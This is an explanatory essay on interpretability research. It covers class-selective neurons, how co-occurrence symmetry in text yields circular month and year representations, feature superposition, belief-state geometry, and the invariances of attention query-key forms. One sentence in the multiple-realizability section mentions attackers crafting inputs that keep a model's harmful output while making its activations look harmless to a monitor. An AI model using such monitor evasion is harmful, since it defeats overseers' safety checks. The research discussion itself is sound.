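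Class-selective neurons in image classifiers are a good test of this assumption. A neuron's selectivity is the difference between its average activation on the class that activates it most and its average on all other classes, divided by the sum of those two averages. A neuron that averages 6 on pictures of goldfish and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2) / (6 + 2), or 0.5.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, studied these neurons in ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. In the early and middle layers of the trained network, removing the most selective neurons reduced accuracy less than removing neurons at random. Their contribution to the trained network's accuracy therefore doesn't explain why these layers have selective neurons.

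The training history was more informative. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training data), then fell over the next few in most of these layers. Removing selective neurons did more harm early in training than later, but always less than removing random ones. Ranadive and colleagues then trained new networks with a penalty on selectivity in the early and middle layers. Accuracy was much worse when the penalty applied from the start, but about the same as without it when the penalty began after the first epoch or later. They conclude that selective neurons in a finished network are left over from a brief period when the network needed them.

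If so, lowering the loss doesn't explain these neurons, but having helped when they formed still might. Supporting that second explanation requires checkpoints and new training runs, because studying a circuit in the finished model isn't enough.

The experiment shows more clearly when selectivity matters than why. A strong penalty on a newly initialised network might interfere with learning in other ways, and strongly encouraging selectivity at the start also made the network worse. Networks slowly recovered if the researchers lifted the penalty after the first few epochs, so early selectivity may speed up learning without being necessary. Ranadive and colleagues speculate that the network is nearly linear at first, which lets later layers use class information from earlier ones as a shortcut, but they say the mechanism is unknown. Biderman and colleagues cite the case as a success for studying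 training and call selectivity a side effect, although the penalty results suggest that it helps early in training.

### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by four conditions on its explanations. The explanations must be model-level, meaning they are about the network itself, not a product built around it with tools or special prompts. They must be ontic, meaning they refer to things that really exist in the network, not convenient fictions. They must be causal-mechanistic, meaning they follow a continuous chain from cause to effect. They must also be falsifiable.

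This excludes explanations that rest only on correlations, general laws, or a thing's purpose, as in "the heart exists to pump blood". Many common answers to questions about training take these forms. The claim that networks learn simple statistical patterns before complicated ones is a general law, and "it lowers the loss" resembles an explanation by purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves classify as non-ontic the hypothesis that training favours efficient circuits, which produce the same outputs with smaller weights.

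The four conditions don't exclude every account of training. A description of how successive updates built a circuit could refer to real weights, follow a causal chain and be falsifiable. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge an explanation by how closely its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer, so two identical models with different training histories have the same explanation. Their definition sets the boundaries of a field and isn't evidence about whether circuits can explain training. They say that research outside those boundaries may still be useful.

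Another dispute about explanation in general is whether each model has a unique ideal explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that it does, which is difficult to square with the XOR results. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) rejects the idea of one true way to divide up a network. Biologists study molecules, cells or whole organisms depending on what they want to know. This is reasonable for explanations at different levels, but Méloux and colleagues held the level and purpose fixed and still found conflicting explanations. They suggest either adopting stricter criteria or accepting any explanation that lets us predict and control the network's behaviour.

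### Multiple realizability and the imprint of the data

Philosophers call a state multiply realizable if different physical arrangements can produce it. Pain is the usual example, since humans and octopuses may both feel it with very different nervous systems. Some critics of mechanistic interpretability apply the idea to neural networks, arguing that if many internal arrangements can produce the same behaviour, knowing one of them is of limited help in predicting or controlling that behaviour.

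Much of their evidence comes from changes within a single trained model. Yavuz recounts earlier findings that when researchers ablate one component, later components can take over its function. Attackers have also found inputs that preserve a model's harmful output while making its activations look harmless to a monitor. These are good reasons to be careful with ablations and monitors, but they don't explain why training produced the original mechanism. Multiple realizability matters for training when separate runs arrive at the same behaviour by different mechanisms, which is the third premise of the argument above. The behaviour alone then can't explain why a run formed one mechanism rather than another.

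A more radical argument from online forums is that researchers should study the dataset's imprint on the model rather than the model's weights. On this view, a network's abilities come from patterns in its training data, much as a king's position is explained by the society that produced him and not by his molecules. Its proponents add that a pattern's imprint need not be concentrated in one part of the network.

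The claim that imprints are too scattered to study is about explanation in general, and there is evidence against it. About 200 neurons were enough for subject-verb agreement in Llama, and 28 performed most of the computation for adding months. Even a widely distributed imprint may lie along a few directions that researchers can find.

The claim about where abilities come from does concern training, and it is partly right. But the result of training depends on the initial weights and the update rule as well as the data. Testing whether a pattern in the data shaped the network's representations also requires looking inside the network. A researcher would have to derive from the data what shape a representation should take, then measure whether the trained model's representation has that shape.

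## Relations in the training data that fix the shape of representations

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) prove that in a simple kind of language model, one regularity in how often pairs of words appear near each other in text is enough to produce circles and rippled curves. Months that are close in the calendar appear in similar contexts. Researchers have used the proof to calculate what shape this should produce, and have compared it with the circle of months in trained models.

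In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call this kind of work learning mechanics. They hope it will be the physics of neural networks, with mechanistic interpretability as the biology.

### From word counts to coordinates

The proof concerns word embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. These models learn only from which words appear near which others, so the relevant data fit in a single table. Let P_i be the probability of word i, and P_ij the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of i and j. If words were scattered at random, P_ij would equal P_i × P_j. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M records the departure from chance:

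M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j))

A pair that appears together exactly as often as expected by chance scores 0. A pair at three times the chance rate scores 1, one at a third of it scores −1, and one that never appears together scores −2. The score is close to pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of the ratio between the actual rate and the chance rate.

Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed what word2vec does with this table. Its training approximately searches for vectors whose dot products match the scores, by minimising

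‖W Wᵀ − M‖²

where each row of W is one word's vector. With *d* dimensions available, the best solution uses the top *d* eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Each eigenvector here has one entry per word. Multiplying the entries by the square root of the eigenvalue gives every word its coordinate along one axis.

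The four seasons make the smallest interesting case. Suppose each season scores 1 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −1 with the opposite season:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Spring | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Summer | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (2, 0, −2, 0), so that list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. The list (0, 1, 0, −1) is another, also with eigenvalue 2. The remaining two, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), have eigenvalue 0 and contribute nothing. Scaling the first two to length one means dividing by √2, and multiplying by the square root of the eigenvalue undoes the division. The embeddings are therefore

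winter (1, 0), spring (0, 1), summer (−1, 0), autumn (0, −1)

These are four points on a circle of radius one, in calendar order, and their dot products reproduce the table. Because the two eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of the circle reproduces the table equally well. The data fix the shape but not its orientation, so they can't explain why a particular coordinate carries a particular part of the circle.

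The seasons form a circle because each score depends only on how far apart two seasons are. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. If it holds around a cycle, each row of the matrix is the row above shifted by one place, and waves are always eigenvectors. To see why, take a wave cos θ. Each entry of the product is a weighted sum of the wave's value at one position and its values at equal distances on either side. Two such values add up to

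cos(θ − δ) + cos(θ + δ) = 2 cos δ cos θ

which is the wave's value at θ times a number that is the same at every position. The matrix therefore only rescales the wave, whatever the scores are. The coordinates of the seasons are indeed the cosine and sine of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The scores matter only for the eigenvalues, which determine how large each wave is.

### Ripples, open curves and dates

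In the seasons example, only one frequency has a nonzero eigenvalue. If neighbouring seasons instead score 0.1 and opposite seasons −0.6, the eigenvalue of the original pair of waves becomes 1.6. The list (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 0.6, but it moves all the seasons by the same amount, so subtracting their average removes it. The list (1, −1, 1, −1), a wave of twice the frequency, has eigenvalue 0.2. The seasons now lie on a circle of radius 0.89, alternately raised and lowered by 0.22. Researchers had seen this saddle shape in representations of the months and compared it to a Pringle.

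In real text, the scores between months fall off roughly exponentially as the gap grows. Karkada and colleagues show that the size of each wave is then proportional to

1 / √(1 + σ²k²)

where k is the wave's frequency and σ measures how slowly the scores fall. Higher frequencies are therefore always smaller. If the scores fell by a factor of *e* every six months, the second wave would be about half the size of the first and the third about a third. A plot of the two largest components shows a circle, and the ripples appear in the later ones.

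Gurnee and colleagues explained ripples by the need to pack many distinguishable values into a few dimensions. Their explanation is compatible with the theorem's account, because it concerns why ripples are useful rather than what in the data would produce them. But the theorem doesn't directly cover the curve they studied, since text contains no word that means "42 characters into the line".

Historical years don't wrap around, so their curve has two ends. The eigenvectors are still sines and cosines, but their frequencies are no longer whole multiples of a fundamental frequency. In a plot of the two largest components, the years form an open loop.

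The waves also explain why linear probes can read off dates and map coordinates so well. A straight line can be written as a sum of sine waves. Over one full period, the first wave accounts for 61 per cent of the line's variance and the first three for 83 per cent, so a probe that adds up a few components can recover most of the coordinate. Karkada and colleagues prove that with *r* components the squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/*r* for a timeline and 1/√*r* for a map. They trained probes on 60 randomly chosen years from 1900 to 2020, and the training error fell at about the predicted rate as they added components. As with the character count, a good linear probe for dates doesn't imply that the model represents them along a straight line.

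### Wikipedia and Gemma

Real text might not satisfy the assumption of translation symmetry, so Karkada and colleagues checked it on 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of the 25,000 most common words. They counted pairs up to 16 words apart and gave closer pairs more weight. The scores between months depended mainly on the gap between them. They fitted an exponential curve to these scores and used it to predict the embeddings, which matched closely. Years fitted too, with kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has many articles about those wars and the years around them break the symmetry. The kinks are good evidence for the theory because they appear where the data depart from the assumption.

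The team calculated its Wikipedia embeddings directly from the eigenvectors of M instead of running word2vec. These results therefore test whether text has the symmetry, while the claim that training finds the eigenvectors rests on earlier work. The simplest form of the proof also requires M to have no negative eigenvalues, but about half of the Wikipedia matrix's eigenvalues are negative. A more general version allows negative eigenvalues. The simple version usually predicts curves of the wrong overall size, but it appears to get the frequencies and relative sizes of their waves right.

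Language models provide a more independent test, because nobody computes their weights from a co-occurrence matrix. Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded the activations at the last token. The months formed a rippled circle and the years an open curve. The largest components for the 48 contiguous US states varied slowly across the map, as the theory predicts for places. The comparison is mostly visual, and some of the structure came from tokenization rather than meaning. Years with the same final digits had similar activations because Gemma splits years into digits. For the states, the researchers left out the largest component because it mainly distinguished two-token names, such as New York, from the others.

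The theory gives each word one vector, so it can't describe how a transformer uses context to correct a shape that word counts alone would distort. The word "May", for example, lies off the circle in the Wikipedia embeddings because it is also a verb, and the researchers excluded it when they computed the axes. Gemma also places "May" off the circle at every layer when given the word alone. When the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the distortion fades from one layer to the next.

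The proof covers only word embeddings, so it does not explain why transformers' representations look similar. Karkada and colleagues point to studies in which language models learned pairwise statistics before more complicated ones, and suggest that models build their later computations on the structure learned from these pairwise statistics. They did not test this directly, for example by training a language model on text with altered seasonal statistics and checking whether the circle changes too.

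If the suggestion is right, it explains why Llama represents months in a circle that it doesn't seem to use for arithmetic. The theory gives positions only for words that occur in text, so it doesn't imply that the gaps between those positions mean anything.

### Deleting every pairing of two months

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle comes from sentences that mention two months, such as "between March and April". They set every score between two months to zero, as if months appeared together only as often as chance predicts. Their abstract describes this as removing all sentences in which two months appear together, but they actually edited the matrix, which left the months' scores with all other words unchanged.

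In embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors came close to the deleted scores. This is possible because 1,000 dimensions are too few to reproduce a table of 25,000 words exactly, including the zeros. The embeddings keep only the strongest patterns in the table, and the time of year affects many words besides the months. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" appears more often near "August".

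A larger version of the seasons example shows how other words restore the circle. If each season has nine companion words with the same scores as the season itself, there are 40 words in all, and the eigenvalue of the main pair of waves is 20. Setting all the scores among the four season names to zero lowers this eigenvalue only to 19.8. When two dimensions are kept, the season names still form a circle, with a radius of 0.91 instead of 1. The dot product of "winter" and "summer" is −0.83, although their score was set to zero. With only one companion word per season, the names still form a circle, with a radius of 0.67.

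Karkada and colleagues prove the general version. The important eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, but deleting the scores among the twelve months always changes the same 144 entries, so with enough seasonal words the deletion makes almost no difference.

The researchers also tried a small table containing only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with no scores between months. The months still came out in order, but they didn't when the numbers "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words. As the researchers added more words alongside the months, the error fell, and it fell faster with seasonal words than with random ones. This comparison makes the explanation more convincing than the survival of the circle would on its own, because it shows that seasonal words contribute more to the order than other words do.

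Someone who removed the most relevant-looking data and saw the circle survive might wrongly conclude that the data weren't responsible. In this case the cause is a pattern spread over much of the vocabulary, which doesn't depend on any small set of word pairs.

### Chords and stars

Shifting every month by the same number of places is one kind of symmetry. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to any group of moves that leaves the co-occurrence scores unchanged and can carry any word in the set to any other. Each such group has a known family of basic patterns that play the role of sines and cosines. The embeddings must consist of those patterns, and the scores determine which ones are largest.

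The first new case is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. One can shift a chord in pitch or reflect it, which turns major into minor. If only the relation between two chords matters, 19 numbers should be enough to fill a table of chord pairs that otherwise needs 300. Those 19 numbers accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in the real table, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close to that figure.

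The theory then predicts that major and minor chords lie on interleaved circles, but it allows several kinds of circle. In the largest one, each semitone moves a chord by 150 degrees. A fifth is seven semitones, or 1,050 degrees, which is the same as −30 degrees, so chords a fifth apart are next to each other. This arrangement is the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory. The predicted positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the embeddings.

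As with the months, this match largely follows from the table's symmetry. Storan and colleagues also found the circle of fifths in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, with a similarity of 0.91. They based that prediction on the model's activations instead of co-occurrence counts, and chose a layer where the pattern was strong. The result shows that the transformer's representations of chords have the symmetry, but they did not derive the symmetry from the model's training data.

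The second case is the night sky. Other researchers had found that large language models, when asked which stars are near each other, arrange 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, the theory predicts both the sphere and finer waves on its surface, called spherical harmonics. Storan and colleagues found these waves in the expected order in five of the seven models they examined. The waves are stronger evidence for the theory than the sphere is, because the researchers who found the sphere weren't looking for them.

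The evidence linking the sphere to text is weaker. When Storan and colleagues compared objects' embeddings from four astronomy books with the objects' true positions in the sky, the cosine similarity was 0.55, against 0.22 when they shuffled the objects. For the largest language model, the figures were 0.92 and 0.12. But they had picked the four books out of 24 because their word counts correlated with true positions, which favours the result. A general sample of Wikipedia 130 times larger showed no such correlation. The researchers argue from simulations that 32 to 64 times as much stargazing text would raise the similarity to the model's level. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the model learned the sphere this way.

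Many concepts lack this symmetry. In a hierarchy such as animal, mammal and dog, general and specific terms play different roles, so any reshuffling of the words changes some of their relations. Language models still represent hierarchies with a recognisable geometry, which Karkada and colleagues say their theory does not explain.

### Correlated features in superposition

The data also affect how features share dimensions. In the earlier example of three features in two neurons, the features were independent, so anything one feature added to another's readout was an error that the ReLU had to remove. *Toy Models of Superposition* noted that correlated features sometimes merge, but said that a full theory of such cases was still far off. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) shows that when features are correlated, the overlap between them can help the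 readout.

If two words always appear together, a network could give each its own direction of length one, or give both the same direction with a length of 0.71. With a shared direction, each word contributes 0.5 to its own readout and 0.5 to the other's, so both readouts correctly equal 1. This uses one dimension instead of two, and half the total squared weight. The smaller weights matter because many training procedures include weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero. The disadvantage is that if one word appears alone, both readouts are 0.5.

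Prieto and colleagues trained an autoencoder on lists showing which of 10,000 words occurred in passages of Wikipedia. It compressed each list into a much shorter vector and then reconstructed the list. With a vector of 1,000 numbers, the months formed a circle, and seasonal words lay near the months they accompany. The presence of "December" helped the network recover "Christmas", while the contributions of all twelve months together nearly cancelled out. The network recovered "Beatles" very poorly when it was the only word in the list, but much better among related words. When those related words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU removed the false signal for it. The network can therefore use overlap to help recover a word and use the ReLU to remove false signals for the same word.

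Whether a circle forms depends on how many dimensions the network has. In a test with 12 artificial features whose correlations form a cycle, the network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own direction. In the Wikipedia network, the months also moved towards separate directions as the number of dimensions grew, while the first ten Roman numerals kept an ordered shape.

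Word embeddings, by contrast, keep the circle however many dimensions they have. They are trained to make their dot products match the co-occurrence scores, so the circle is part of the target. The autoencoder only has to recover its input, and arranging words in a circle lets it do so with fewer dimensions. A correct explanation of a circle therefore has to include the training objective and the number of available dimensions as well as the correlations in the data.

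Some circles don't come from correlated inputs. Networks trained to add numbers modulo a fixed number arrange the numbers in a circle, although each pair of numbers appears only once in the data. Prieto and colleagues built a similar task in which a network had to predict the direction from one city to another, using the 1,000 largest US cities. The cities formed a map inside the network. Keeping only the few dimensions that encode the map lowered accuracy from 98 to 93 per cent, while removing them lowered it to 22 per cent. Here the network represents coordinates because computing the answer requires them. Circles that look alike can therefore have different origins. One way to distinguish them is to check whether the items appear together in the data in a pattern that matches the shape.

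### Beliefs about a hidden state

Counts of word pairs can't capture every relation in text. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) considers data from a source that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each move. To predict the tokens as well as possible, an observer must track the probability of each hidden state. The paper calls this list of probabilities a belief state.

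One of their examples is a source that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1. An observer who has seen no tokens gives each of the three steps a probability of ⅓. Suppose the first token is 1. It could be the fixed 1 or, half as likely, a random digit that came up 1. The next token is therefore the random digit with probability ⅔ and the fixed 0 with probability ⅓. If that token turns out to be 0, then by the same reasoning the token after it is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In general, if η is the current belief and T is the matrix of probabilities for emitting the observed token while moving from one state to another, the new belief is ηT divided by the sum of its entries.

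Before any tokens, and again after "10", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the two beliefs imply different probabilities for later tokens. After "10", another 0 must be the fixed 0, so a 1 is certain to follow. At the start, a 0 is followed by a 1 with probability 2/3. Representing the two beliefs differently is therefore useful even for a model trained to predict only the next token.

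When a source has three hidden states, every belief about which state it is in is a point in a triangle. For a source called Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3's output and fitted a linear map from the residual stream to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations formed the fractal, which became sharper during training. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone had not produced the fractal. The map also worked on inputs they had not used to fit it.

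A second source is a better test of whether pairwise statistics are enough. It emits two random digits and then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. Any one digit reveals nothing about any other, so every pair appears together at the chance rate and a theory of pairwise counts predicts no structure. The transformer nevertheless represented the 36 possible belief states. The distances between its representations matched the distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the distances between next-token predictions. No single layer contained the whole arrangement, and the researchers found it only by combining activations from all layers.

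These sources have three to five hidden states and a vocabulary of two or three tokens. Ordinary language would have far more states than the residual stream has dimensions, so a model could store at most a compressed version of the correct beliefs. Nobody can compute those beliefs for comparison. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the transformer uses the geometry to update its beliefs.

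The need to predict well also doesn't fully determine the geometry. A transformer with weights set by hand predicts the second source perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The structure of the data can therefore explain which distinctions a good predictor has to keep, but the linear arrangement must depend partly on how training finds the weights.

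## The geometry of attention

A transformer can use these representations to relate one token to another only through its attention heads, and neurons are a poor way to describe a head. Unlike feed-forward neurons, query and key coordinates have no nonlinearity of their own, because the head multiplies them together and sums the products before applying softmax. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) points out that this allows continuous rotations of a head's internal coordinates, not just reorderings.

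### Scoring and copying

Let x be the residual stream vector at the position that is attending, and y the vector at a position it might attend to. The score is the dot product of the query W_Q x and the key W_K y:

score(x, y) = (W_Q x)ᵀ(W_K y) = xᵀB y, where B = W_Qᵀ W_K

Models also divide the score by a constant, which makes no difference here. The function xᵀB y is the head's query-key form, and it is bilinear, meaning linear in each token vector separately. If x is a sum of two features and y is a sum of three, the score is a sum of six terms, one for each pair of features.

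With attention weights a₁, a₂ and so on, the head writes

a₁C y₁ + a₂C y₂ + …, where C = W_O W_V

into the residual stream. The matrix C is the output-value map. B determines which tokens the head reads from, and C determines what it copies from them. The separate query, key, value and output matrices matter only through these two products, as *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) also notes.

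### Why single coordinates have no fixed meaning

Take any invertible matrix A. Replace W_Q with A W_Q, and W_K with A⁻ᵀ W_K, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A's transpose. The new score is

(A W_Q x)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀ W_K y) = xᵀ W_Qᵀ (Aᵀ A⁻ᵀ) W_K y = xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K y

because Aᵀ times A⁻ᵀ is the identity matrix. Every score stays the same, and so does everything the model computes from the scores. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) shows that this still holds when queries and keys include bias terms, as long as the biases change in the same way.

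For a two-dimensional example, let the query be (1, 2) and the key (3, 1), and let A have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Then A⁻ᵀ has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1).

| | Query | Key | Products of coordinates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original head | (1, 2) | (3, 1) | 3 and 2 | 5 |
| Changed head | (3, 2) | (3, −2) | 9 and −4 | 5 |

Setting the second query coordinate to zero lowers the score to 3 in the original head and raises it to 9 in the changed one, so the coordinate seems to favour attention to this token in the first head and oppose it in the second. But the two heads behave identically on every input, so the effect of ablating one coordinate depends as much on the choice of coordinates as on the head.

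The same freedom exists between values and outputs. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) also proves the converse, that two attention blocks computing the same function can differ only in the order of their heads and by changes of coordinates like these. The theorem requires the weight matrices to have full rank and no two heads in a block to share a query-key form. Under those conditions, a head's function determines B and C but nothing more about its weights.

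Many current models, including Llama, use rotary position encoding, which narrows this freedom. It groups the query and key coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The score becomes xᵀ W_Qᵀ R W_K y, where the rotation R depends on the distance between the two tokens. Since R now stands between Aᵀ and A⁻ᵀ, they cancel only if Aᵀ commutes with R. Tran and colleagues prove that A can only rotate and rescale each pair separately. For a head with 64 query coordinates, this reduces the free parameters in A from 4,096 to 64.

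A rotary model therefore does not allow the shear in the example above. Each pair of coordinates now has a meaning as a plane with its own rotation speed, but the individual axes within the plane still have no meaning. Values keep their full rotational freedom (*GaugeQuant*, 2026). In models where several query heads share one key head, all the heads in the group must use the same rotation (*Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs*, 2025).

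### What the query-key form contains

The rank of B is the number of independent directions it uses. If the residual stream has 1,024 dimensions and each head has 64 query coordinates, B has over a million entries but a rank of at most 64. The head's scores are therefore unaffected by at least 960 dimensions of the attending token and at least 960 of the attended one.

A singular value decomposition shows which directions it does use:

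score(x, y) = σ₁(a₁·x)(b₁·y) + σ₂(a₂·x)(b₂·y) + …

Each term pairs a direction a in the attending token with a direction b in the attended token, and σ is the strength of the pairing. One term might match verbs with their subjects. But the decomposition requires the a directions to be at right angles to each other, and likewise the b directions, so it can mix up overlapping features, as principal components can. A large σ also matters little if real tokens hardly vary along those directions.

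B also splits in exactly one way into a symmetric part, (B + Bᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (B − Bᵀ)/2. Suppose B has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and the tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The score from the first token to the second is 2, and the score from the second to the first is 0. The symmetric part contributes 1 to both scores, while the antisymmetric part contributes 1 to the first score and −1 to the second. *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026) describes the symmetric part as capturing mutual similarity and the antisymmetric part as capturing direction.

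### How the training objective shapes the form

Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, connect this split to what a model is trained to predict. They show that when token j helps predict token i, training adds a multiple of x_i x_jᵀ to B. Models like BERT fill in missing words using the text on both sides, so each token of a pair helps predict the other. The two updates are roughly transposes of each other, so their sum is nearly symmetric. A model that predicts the next token uses only earlier tokens to predict later ones, so the transposed update is missing. Saponati and colleagues prove that B should then tend to have a few columns with unusually large norms.

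Published models fit both predictions. BERT-style models had more symmetric forms than models such as GPT, Llama 3 and Mistral, which had more dominant columns. These models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also trained 12-layer transformers from scratch in both modes. The same differences developed during training on all three datasets. Starting BERT-style models with symmetric matrices made them learn faster and reach higher accuracy on language tasks.

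This is one of the clearer explanations of why training produces a particular structure, because the researchers derived the structure from the objective and then varied the objective. But the two modes also differ in which tokens a head can see, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the objective. The symmetry result is more fundamental than the column result, because rotating the whole residual stream keeps a symmetric B symmetric but can spread a large column over many columns. In rotary models such as Llama 3, the product of the query and key matrices gives the attention score only for two tokens at distance zero.

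The training data can shape attention as well. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes a transformer trained on 16 rotated versions of each object in ModelNet10, a collection of three-dimensional objects. Its attention weights hardly changed when new objects were rotated. If B were a multiple of the identity matrix, every score would be a multiple of x·y and no rotation could change it. But stable attention weights do not prove that B has this form, because adding the same amount to all the scores at one position leaves the softmax output unchanged, so the weights can stay the same even when the scores change.

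### Comparing two curves by rotating one of them

A head can use both parts of B to compare two quantities. In the line-break study by Gurnee and colleagues, heads compare the character count with the line width by rotating the curve that represents one relative to the curve that represents the other. This rotation is in the heads' learned weights and is separate from the rotation that rotary encoding applies based on a token's position.

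To see how this works, suppose that both quantities lie on the same circle, with each character taking up 2.4 degrees. The current token carries the count at angle θ, and an earlier line break carries the width at angle φ. Let B rotate the count forward by 12 degrees, or five characters, before taking the dot product:

score = cos(φ − θ − 12°)

The score is highest when five characters remain, whether the line is 50 or 100 characters wide. The same rotation therefore works for every width, without a separate rule for each combination of count and width.

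The formula expands to 0.98 cos(φ − θ) + 0.21 sin(φ − θ). The cosine term comes from the symmetric part of B and measures how close the two quantities are. The sine term comes from the antisymmetric part and depends on which one is larger. With the symmetric part alone, a line three characters short of the limit would get the same score as one three characters over it.

On a plain circle, this comparison is rather imprecise, because the score is still 0.81 with 20 characters left. On the rippled curve from the earlier example, that score falls to 0.27 if the head rotates each of the curve's three waves to match, while the score with eight characters left is 0.96. The ripples therefore make the head much more selective. It still can't distinguish two characters left from eight, because both are three away from the peak. A second head with a different angle could separate them.

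A real model can keep the count and the width in different subspaces, which the simplification leaves out. In that case, B has to map one subspace to the other as well as rotate it. The score is also only half of the mechanism, because C has to write something that later layers can use.

### Small transformers with known answers

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) argue in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* that keys, queries and values have particular geometric roles in Bayesian inference, the updating of probabilities from evidence. Natural text has no known correct posterior (the probabilities one should hold after seeing the evidence), so they built tasks that have one and called them "Bayesian wind tunnels". Every sequence uses a new random problem from a space far too large to memorise.

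In the main task, a random rule pairs each of 20 inputs with a different output. The model sees some of the pairs and predicts the output for a new input. After 16 pairs, four outputs remain, so the correct prediction gives each a probability of 0.25 and has an entropy, or uncertainty, of 2 bits. A second task has five hidden states, with new transition and emission probabilities for every sequence, and requires the kind of belief update that Shai and colleagues studied. A third tests whether the model can recall a target when given its cue, and a fourth is linear regression with noisy data.

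Agarwal and colleagues measured the average gap between the entropy of the model's prediction and the exact entropy. They compared small transformers with Mamba, which updates an internal state in a way that depends on the input; the LSTM, an older recurrent network; and a plain feed-forward network (MLP).

| Model | Error on pairing task (bits) | Error on hidden-state task (bits) | Recall accuracy |
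|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | not reported |

Elsewhere the paper gives the transformer's error as 0.003 bits on the pairing task and 0.000075 on the hidden-state task. It attributes the discrepancy on the hidden-state task to a separately optimised model, but that model was almost the same size and the error differs by a factor of about 650. The exact precision is therefore uncertain, though the gap between the transformer and the MLP is large on any of these figures. Two distributions can have the same entropy and still differ, so the researchers also compared the full predictions. Matching the exact answers would have meant moving about 2 to 3 per cent of the probability. On regression, the transformer's divergence from the exact answer was 0.034 nats, against 0.22 for the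 MLP.

The hidden-state result also held on longer sequences. The optimised transformer was trained on sequences of 20 observations, and its error rose only to 0.029 bits on sequences of 50. A variant trained without attention in the top two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits at the training length but 1.79 bits at 50. Attention in the late layers therefore matters for continuing the update beyond the training length.

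The comparison also limits what attention can explain. An LSTM has no attention but nearly matched the transformer on the pairing task, which requires only keeping track of the outputs already used. Mamba did better than the transformer on the hidden-state task. The transformer beat both only on recall, which makes sense because attention can match a query directly with the key of an earlier cue.

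### The roles of keys, values and layers

Agarwal and colleagues divide the transformer's computation into three stages:

1. In the first layer, keys for different inputs point in nearly perpendicular directions, which gives the model a separate slot for each hypothesis.
2. In the middle layers, queries align more and more with the keys of hypotheses that are still possible.
3. In the last layers, attention outputs spread along a curve ordered by the entropy of the correct answer.

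The third stage developed late in training, between steps 100,000 and 150,000. The curve became smoother and predictions improved when few options remained, while the attention weights hardly changed. Linear probes for entropy improved most across the feed-forward blocks. The researchers conclude that attention mostly moves information and the feed-forward blocks do most of the numerical updating.

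The evidence for the first stage is weak. The keys had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.052, compared with a reported 0.082 for random vectors in 192 dimensions. But the standard formula for random vectors in d dimensions, √(2/(πd)), gives only 0.058 for d = 192. In the hidden-state model, which has 256 dimensions, the measured value was 0.061 and the formula gives 0.050. By this standard, the keys are slightly closer to perpendicular than random vectors in the first model and further from perpendicular in the hidden-state model.

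A more basic problem is that changing coordinates can alter the angles between keys without altering any score, as the invariance proof shows. The keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but the A⁻ᵀ from the earlier example turns them into (1, −1) and (0, 1), with a cosine of −0.71. Perpendicular keys may be evidence of which weights training tends to produce, but a head can separate hypotheses without them. A curve of values depends less on the choice of coordinates, since an invertible linear map can stretch it but can't break it or change the order of its points.

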